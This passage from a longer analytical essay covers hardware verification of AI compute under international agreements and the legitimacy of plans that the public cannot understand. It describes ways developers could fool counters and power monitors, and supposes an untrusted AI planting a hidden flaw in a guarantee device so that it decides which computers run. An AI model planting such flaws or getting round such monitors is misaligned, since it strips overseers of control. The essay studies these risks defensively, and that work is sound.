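Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and davidad (2025) propose using a device to do the third party's job in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. ARIA commissioned the work. The device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or *flexHEG*, has a small "guarantee processor" and a sealed enclosure that holds both this processor and the AI chip. If anyone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

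Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* how these devices could count the operations used to produce a model when thousands of chips have worked on it. In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving a chip passes through its guarantee processor.

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its counter starts at zero.
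2. The counter rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data, with the count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip.

The logs have to list each chip separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, B would send back a total of 3,000, which A would add to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A gets the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes. At the end, the device can sign a certificate that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the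 model's design.

A developer might try to cheat by saving a half-trained model, clearing the counters and reloading the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or having the device refuse the data until it is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting ten times.

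The weak point is the enclosure, which has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best enclosures available today. But a state that wanted to train a large model would have to break into thousands of them without leaving marks an inspector would notice.

### Doing some of the work again

Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the training that a developer has declared.

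1. During training, a secure device records the chips' memory at random moments and keeps a *hash* of each recording. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of these recordings. The developer hands them over, with the code and data that supposedly led from each one to the next.
3. The inspectors check the hashes, run the code themselves and see whether they get the same result.

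Rerunning random samples of the reported work is a good way to detect large-scale cheating. If a developer uses 4% of the chips' time for a forbidden run and reports made-up permitted work in its place, inspectors who rerun 100 random samples have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false report. They would be much less likely to catch a single brief violation, like the one spoiled weld in the bridge, but nobody can train a large model in one short burst.

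The inspectors have to repeat the work in a data centre that both countries trust. The developer must be sure that the data centre won't leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that it won't fake the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Repeating the work also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, because a developer who had found a faster way to do the declared work could use the time saved for something forbidden.

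### Watching power and connections

Inspectors can look for hidden work with an electricity meter, because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation depends on things the operator controls, such as how precisely the chip stores each number. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the chips' entire declared capacity. With further restrictions, including repeating the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to about 6% of that capacity. If the same figure applied to the 10,000-chip site, inspectors still couldn't rule out 430,000 hidden chip-hours a month, which is more than a forbidden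 run needs.

Electrical readings may be better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to a single chip's power supply, recorded a baseline during permitted work, and flagged readings that differed from it. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, the monitor can miss later training. The test also didn't include an operator who adapts to the detector.

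A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions only have to send out text. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections leaving each group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups could serve customers but couldn't efficiently train one model together. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would work less well if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

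### How soon the equipment could be ready

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well these would work against a loyal workforce. They expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

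Estimates of how long flexHEGs would take to develop and deploy vary with the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) suggests that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four years for deployment if the device is easy to integrate. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years if manufacturers have to build it into new chips, which includes one to four years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become obsolete.

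Two reviews from 2026 suggest that much of the work remains. Some chips can already sign a statement of which program they loaded, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as "requires R&D" for governing AI. Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

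Some of that testing has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures.

### A precedent from nuclear disarmament

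If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each wants to know that the other is dismantling real ones, but neither will let the other see how its warheads work. Engineers tried to solve this with an electronic box that would measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, but either side might have rigged the box.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method based on *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) explains a version that uses photographic film.

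The inspectors start with a reference warhead they have good reason to think is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host country secretly prepares two films, each carrying the negative of the image a real warhead should produce, and seals each film in a box. The inspectors choose at random which box goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead they want to test. Then radiation passes through both warheads onto the films. If the warheads match, each positive image cancels its negative, and both films come out the same flat grey.

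Suppose each spot on the film needs 1,000 particles to turn the right shade of grey. If a real warhead lets 300 particles through at some spot, the host exposes that spot to 700 in advance. A fake that let 400 through would bring the total to 1,100 and leave a dark patch. The host could prepare one film to match the fake, but the inspectors would have a 50% chance of putting that film behind the real warhead. If they repeat the test ten times with fresh films, the host's chance of avoiding detection falls to about 1 in 1,000.

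*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later described a system for comparing real objects. Negotiators had worried about warhead secrets for decades before anyone thought of this method, yet a physicist on either side can work through it in an afternoon. This counts against premise 3, because people can check the idea even if they couldn't have invented it. They also don't have to trust the inventors, so it would hardly matter if an AI had invented it.

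A flexHEG is much harder to trust than the sealed films because, like the suspicious electronic box, it has a processor that handles the secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method closer to the films, which records an AI cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides must trust. The recording is raw evidence, and somebody still has to analyse it to show that the work was within the rules.

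Cryptographers have found other methods that require very little trust. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype for tracking warheads that combines hash functions from both countries, so that neither has to rely entirely on the other's. An AI could help find more such methods.

### Whether rivals could trust a device designed by an AI

Suppose an AI designs a guarantee processor, and the two governments think the AI might have planted a flaw. They would begin with the specification, which might require that the device never sign a certificate for a model that took more than 10²⁴ operations. The negotiators have to decide what counts as an operation and how much data can enter without an explanation, and the AI might suggest a definition with a loophole. A proof can't show whether they have written the right rule. But the specification can be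 fairly short, so experts from both countries can argue over every line.

A proof can show that the design meets the specification for any data the device receives. Each country could write its own program to check the proof, so neither would have to trust the AI or the other country's software. A guarantee processor suits formal verification because it can be smaller, simpler and slower than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of Nvidia's control processors appears to be formally verified already.

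But the proof covers only the design, not the manufactured device. In her 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. That reason has to come from physical inspection. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each side's experts take apart randomly chosen devices and compare them with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

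Suppose a factory makes 100,000 devices and alters 1% of them. Experts who take apart 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the factory alters only ten, the chance of finding one falls to about 3%, but ten chips can't train a large model. Ten altered devices could still leak secrets, so sampling protects the limit on training better than it protects confidentiality.

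Some flaws don't appear in either the proof or a scan of the circuits. A proof treats a circuit as a set of logical rules, but a real circuit also gives off heat and responds to changes in voltage. An attacker may read secrets from its power use, or make it skip a security check by disturbing its power supply. Engineers have to look for these weaknesses by attacking real devices in a laboratory. They can't be sure of finding them all, especially if a very capable AI chose a weakness that no human engineer knows about.

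Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and acting only when at least two agree. This protects against one dishonest factory, but not against a flaw in a design that all three share. To guard against such a flaw, two teams would have to design the processors separately, preferably with different AI models.

Because the two countries are rivals, each has a strong motive to find any flaw that benefits the other. Their rivalry helps less against a flaw that benefits only the AI. Both countries would want to find such a flaw, but they might not be able to. Petrie and colleagues propose using AI systems to write the more complex checking software, and using at least as much computing power to have other AI systems scrutinise it. An American model and a Chinese model might be reasonably independent reviewers, though less so if one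 had been trained on the other's answers.

The damage from a missed flaw depends on what the device can do. If it only reports on a chip, a flaw might let somebody cheat, and governments might rely on the device when they should have sent inspectors. But a flexHEG can also enforce rules by blocking a chip, and Petrie and colleagues discuss versions that stop working unless the operator installs an approved update every few months. If nearly every AI chip in the world had a device like that, a hidden flaw in it might let an AI decide which computers run. Governments that used an untrusted AI to design the device would be much safer asking for one that can only report.

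### How much time AI could save

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a flexHEG into four projects, and their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. They think an outside group could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million, which is small beside the billions that companies spend on a single data centre. So people could probably do this work without AI.

AI would mainly save time. Nearly 40 of those person-years are for software and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Her programme aims to have AI agents produce formally verified software and hardware designs, but it has not yet achieved this. Petrie and colleagues do not measure how much AI would speed up the research.

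Faster design would help least with devices built into new chips. Even if AI cut the design stage from several years to nothing, older chips would still take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete. Adding devices to existing chips avoids that wait, but factories still have to make the devices, technicians have to install them, and both countries have to test them.

### A component of a plan

A verification device meets only half of the definition of a weak pivotal act. The AI that helps design it could probably be too weak to be dangerous, since the work is mostly ordinary engineering and much of the result can be tested. But the device isn't strong enough to end the acute risk period, because it can't find a hidden data centre, stop a holdout or make anyone sign a treaty.

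A treaty could also start without AI-designed verification, if governments were willing to sign one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, then developing tamper-resistant devices so that fewer inspections are needed.

Even so, better equipment might make governments more willing to make an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), says that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. The AI company staff who asked in July for help with pacing AI development wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so (Fortune, 2026). The new channel between Washington and Beijing, described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), would be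 a natural place to discuss joint tests.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game to estimate when governments would keep an agreement. They think it would be stable if faster detection kept a cheating government's chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less, governments saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they valued victory at no more than about 1.5 times the agreement. If losing is worth nothing, cheating at these thresholds is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If poor verification raised the cheating government's chance of winning to 95%, cheating would be worth about 1.28. A government that saw no risk of catastrophe would value cheating at about 1.13 even with faster detection, so it would have a reason to comply only if verification were much better or it feared AI more.

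## Legitimacy as a reason to prefer plans the public can understand

A plan strong enough to end the acute risk period would change what nearly everyone on Earth is free to do, and most people would have had no part in choosing it. This raises the question of *legitimacy*, which a decision has when the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen otherwise. Verification equipment can show governments that their rivals are keeping an agreement, but it can't give the people living under the agreement a reason to accept it.

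There are two arguments for preferring a plan that the public can understand. The *instrumental argument* is that plans people can't understand tend to fail because they provoke resistance and racing. The *intrinsic argument* is that those who carry out a plan owe the people whose lives it reorders an explanation of their reasons, even if the plan would work without one. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

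Both arguments concern which plan to prefer, not whether any plan is both strong enough and checkable. If Yudkowsky is right that none is, people who care about legitimacy will have to choose between a plan they can't assess and no plan.

### How a plan provokes resistance

The instrumental argument draws on Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which he wrote shortly before proposing pivotal processes. He considers an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here includes hacking into competitors' computers, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, generating media campaigns to get them shut down legally, and threatening to do such things. Critch argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it.

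Some of the harm is inside the laboratory, which has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. This puts off other institutions that might have worked with it. As the staff grows, colleagues know each other less well and may suspect that a recruit who voices doubts is ready to betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company. If the laboratory does build a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence.

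Staff also change jobs, so rivals are likely to hear about the intention. A company that expects an attack on its hardware may fear for its employees' safety, and it has more reason to cut corners and build AGI first. The intention can thus increase the danger the plan is supposed to end.

States would have reason to react too. Christiano argued that they would rightly see a laboratory with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he adds that Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly. If he is right, a laboratory can't count on taking states by surprise.

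These are objections to force rather than to obscurity. "Burn all GPUs" is frightening partly because everyone can understand it. To turn them into an argument against plans that people can't understand, someone has to add a premise about suspicion:

- *Interference.* The states and companies that a plan affects can resist it, or race to act before it does.
- *Suspicion.* If they can't assess the plan, they can't tell whether it will do only what its makers promise, so they have reason to prepare for the worst.
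- *Reaction.* States and companies that expect the worst are likely to resist or race.
- *Cost.* Resistance and racing make the plan more likely to fail, or make a catastrophe more likely before it can work.

If all four are true, a plan that people can assess has a better chance of success, other things being equal.

The interference premise is false if the plan works too quickly for anyone to respond, but then its makers have to keep it secret until they are ready. The suspicion premise is plausible, but easing suspicion doesn't always require a tracing check. If rival governments could examine a plan's limits and run their own programs to check the proof, they might be reassured without following its steps. A clear plan can also provoke more resistance than an obscure one, because a chip manufacturer can see exactly how much business it will lose.

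Critch suggests that a laboratory should demonstrate its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He agrees that humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to build it. One commenter replied that people who discuss pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which they are worried and most institutions aren't, so leaving the job to the United Nations is useless if nobody can make it care. Governments pay far more attention to AI now than they did in 2022, which helps Critch's case, although none has agreed to a halt.

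Another commenter said that a group needs more political support the less technical power it has, while someone who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anybody's cooperation. If that is right, the instrumental argument is strongest for plans like an international halt, which depend on many people's cooperation.

### What a plan's makers owe other people

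If a plan would work and nobody could resist it, the instrumental argument no longer applies, but many philosophers would still object to imposing the plan on people who can't assess it.

One basis for the objection is public justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* defines the general principle that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. "Consensus" theorists typically think everyone must share the same reasons, or at least judge them by common standards. "Convergence" theorists allow reasons to differ, so one country could support a limit on AI chips because it feared losing control of AI, and another because it feared American power.

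This principle doesn't by itself require anyone to understand the law. Most versions depend on what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. People idealised in this way might endorse a plan that no actual person can follow. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that it is patronising to coerce someone on the basis of what an idealised version of them would accept. The intrinsic argument therefore also needs what philosophers call *publicity*, the requirement that people be able to find out whether the justification exists.

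Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that being right doesn't give someone the authority to rule. He grants that some people know better than others what governments should do. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the doctor's expertise can't replace it. Estlund calls the inference that those who know best should rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Other people can reasonably doubt who the experts are, and a justification for ruling them must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't count the objections of people who are, for instance, vicious or simply want to dominate others.

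Estlund also cares about results, because a coin toss is as fair as a vote but would be a bad way to make laws. His model is a jury trial, whose verdict people should normally respect even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. He accepts that more accurate procedures than democracy may exist, but thinks they may not be acceptable to everyone in the way legitimacy requires.

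Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies this reasoning to government by algorithm. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and comprehend them, and that relying on algorithms leaves less room for both. His example is an Amazon warehouse where a computer puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything unless the computer directs them. Danaher thinks people need more than this general grasp of a system's purpose when a government uses it to coerce them. They must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, though they don't need every detail.

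Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, similarly argues that any reasonably competent member of a community should be able to determine whether those in power have the right to it and are using it properly. Suppose a town secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter can't prove they were appointed, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. He also argues that a person who makes every decision by horoscope, and happens to do very well, is less in control of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. By analogy, a society that followed an AI's inexplicable plan would be less self-governing, even if the plan worked.

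The intrinsic argument can be put in three premises:

- *Power.* A plan that ends the acute risk period exercises power over nearly everyone, because it takes away things they could otherwise do.
- *Reasons.* Good results aren't enough to justify power over people. Those who exercise it also owe them reasons they can assess.
- *Opacity.* If nobody can explain a plan, nobody can give such reasons for it.

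On this argument, carrying out a plan that can't be explained to people wrongs them even if it succeeds. That is a reason to prefer a plan they can assess, though other reasons may outweigh it.

The reasons premise is the most controversial. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that citizens are entitled to have competent people exercise power over them competently. If so, they could also object to a plan that was easy to understand but needlessly dangerous.

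The opacity premise is too simple, because most of the explanations Lazar asks for are about how people reached a decision, including which rules and evidence they used and who was responsible. The makers of an inexplicable plan couldn't explain why its steps would work, but they could still explain who had chosen it, what a proof guaranteed and how to challenge the decision.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to them. On that view, an opaque plan might do little wrong if people could still contest and stop it. The paper also argues that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less forcefully to algorithms than to human rulers. But that wouldn't excuse a laboratory or government that carried out an AI's plan, because humans would still have decided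 to use it.

### A safe plan that nobody can explain

A thought experiment can separate the two arguments. Suppose either of two plans would end the acute risk period if it succeeded. The *sealed plan* has no chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody can explain how it works. Any educated adult can understand the *readable plan*, but it has a small chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

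If everyone knows that the sealed plan is safe, rivals have no reason to fear it, so the instrumental argument gives no reason to reject it. But suppose only its makers know, and there is a 15% chance that a suspicious rival will resist and a 20% chance that resistance, if it happens, will lead to a catastrophe. The sealed plan then carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. The table shows when someone holding each view would switch plans, assuming that the readable plan's risk already includes any resistance to it. The figures are invented.

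| View | Prefers the readable plan if its risk is below |
|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter, and everyone knows the sealed plan is safe | Never prefers it |
| Only outcomes matter, and rivals may resist the sealed plan | 3% |
| Understanding is worth half a percentage point of risk, and everyone knows the sealed plan is safe | 0.5% |
| Understanding is worth half a percentage point of risk, and rivals may resist the sealed plan | 3.5% |
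| Understanding is always necessary | Always prefers it |

The second row depends heavily on how suspicious the rivals are. If the chance of resistance is 50%, the switch comes at 10%. If rivals can check a certificate of the plan's safety themselves, it may come close to zero.

Danaher favours a mixed view, which weighs a procedure's results against its other virtues, but he doesn't quantify the trade-off. He rejects judging a procedure by its results alone, which could justify torturing witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, or ignoring results entirely, which could justify a respectful process that led to disaster. Lazar also allows the moral importance of a task to override legitimacy, so he would presumably choose the sealed plan if the readable one had a 20% chance of killing everyone.

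Half a percentage point of extinction risk is 40 million expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for a plan the public can understand. When failure means extinction, the intrinsic argument therefore seems strong enough to decide only very close cases. It counts for more if the readable plan's failure would do little harm. For example, if a treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing, and a collapse would return the world to a 10% risk of catastrophe, the possible collapse adds 0.3 percentage points of risk. Governments might also be able to negotiate another treaty.

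Estlund doesn't fit easily into the table because he asks who has the right to choose. If everyone knew that the sealed plan was safe, no reasonable person could dispute that, and a parliament could perhaps choose the plan much as a patient agrees to an operation. The laboratory that produced it still couldn't impose it just because it was right. Lazar would add that authorisation has to be informed, so the parliament would need to know what the plan would do to people, though perhaps not why it would work.

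Nobody is likely to know that a plan humans can't understand is perfectly safe. If there is a 10% chance that the certificate leaves out an important danger, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, the plan carries a 3% risk even if nobody resists it. That is a good reason to prefer a readable plan with a lower risk, but it is a safety reason and would persuade someone who didn't care about legitimacy.

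### Who has to understand the plan

Lazar asks that a reasonably competent citizen be *able* to determine whether those in power are acting properly, which doesn't require everyone to read a treaty. He thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so a general account of how they make decisions will often be enough. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* instead defends a right that belongs to individuals. A company that lost its chips under a halt might accept the general account and still want to know why officials had classed its computers as a cluster.

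Representatives can study a plan more closely than most voters can, and they can lose office if they choose badly. For example, a legislator could do the arithmetic on the draft treaty's chip limit and find the impossible deadline. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the better informed, and that it avoids the objection that people disagree about who the experts are. If they are right, a plan that representatives understand can satisfy much of the intrinsic argument without making experts the rulers.

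Independent experts can find errors that representatives would miss. But Danaher warns that asking experts to review an algorithm may only replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, since few citizens or judges would feel confident enough to challenge the experts. The experts' agreement is evidence that a plan is safe, but it doesn't give them the right to impose it.

The instrumental argument requires a different group of people to understand the plan. To calm a rival government, a plan has to convince that government's own leaders and the experts they trust. A review conducted only by Americans wouldn't reassure China. The wider public's understanding matters most when a plan needs votes, taxes or widespread obedience.

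### Emergencies, secrets and experts

The most obvious objection is that there may be no time to explain the plan. If a dangerous AI were weeks away and only a sealed plan could stop it, using that plan would be acceptable under every view in the table except the strictest. But whoever gains power in an emergency may be too quick to declare one. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance who may declare an emergency, what they may do and when their powers end. Critch's distinction between humanity having emergency tools and AI developers building them fits this approach.

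Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for people to refuse their consent to an authority, the authority can bind them as if they had agreed. He calls this *normative consent*. Refusing the only plan that could save everyone would surely be wrong, but normative consent still wouldn't clearly permit a laboratory to destroy other people's computers. Estlund says the idea doesn't work in every context, and he finds it plausible for authority rather than for coercion or other invasive acts.

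Some plans also depend on secrecy, as the wartime bomb project did. Lazar accepts that armed forces can't explain their use of AI to their enemies, but thinks they must still explain it, in a secure setting, to people the public has entrusted with oversight. This doesn't help with a sealed plan, because nobody understands it well enough to brief the overseers. A private briefing also doesn't reassure a foreign rival, so it does more to satisfy the intrinsic argument than the instrumental one.

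A further objection is that people already accept vaccines, and treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, without following the science. Danaher acknowledges that deferring to experts is a normal part of public life, but he sees it as a compromise and would rather overcome it if possible. Lazar considers a medical treatment that doctors can't explain but that works better than one they can. Most people would choose the more effective treatment, and he thinks this is reasonable because trials can measure how well it works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result.

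A sealed plan for the whole world could not be fully tested, and the AI or laboratory that produced it might not share the public's goals. A parent may know nothing about immunology, but immunologists can explain a vaccine to one another, and critics can learn the subject and challenge them. This isn't possible with a sealed plan, because no expert understands it. A proof checked by many independent programs could replace some of the trust such a plan requires, but only for the dangers the proof covered.

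### Readable plans without consent

The public may understand a plan without having consented to it. People in China could understand the campaign against sparrows, but it was dangerous to criticise the Party that ordered it. MIRI's draft treaty is also readable, but only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council, so a Brazilian engineer could understand every clause and still have no say in how the council used its powers.

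Theories of public justification offer limited help here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually define the public as the members of one state, and they tend to leave out future generations. A plan to end the acute risk period would also affect people outside that state and people not yet born.

If every reasonable objection could block a plan, hardly any plan would pass. The encyclopedia calls this the most powerful objection to public justification. The philosopher Gerald Gaus replied that people can have good reason to prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. If having no plan means a substantial chance of extinction, nearly everyone has reason to prefer some plan to none, but they may reasonably disagree about which one.

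The word "legitimate" can obscure these differences. Critch's post originally called for "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader objected that the word blends separate complaints. The reader said that calling a Covid test "not legitimate", for example, suggests that it doesn't work, has bad side effects and lacks the regulator's approval, when only one of these may be true. Critch agreed, and changed his text to ask for regulation with support from "a broader base of consensual actors".
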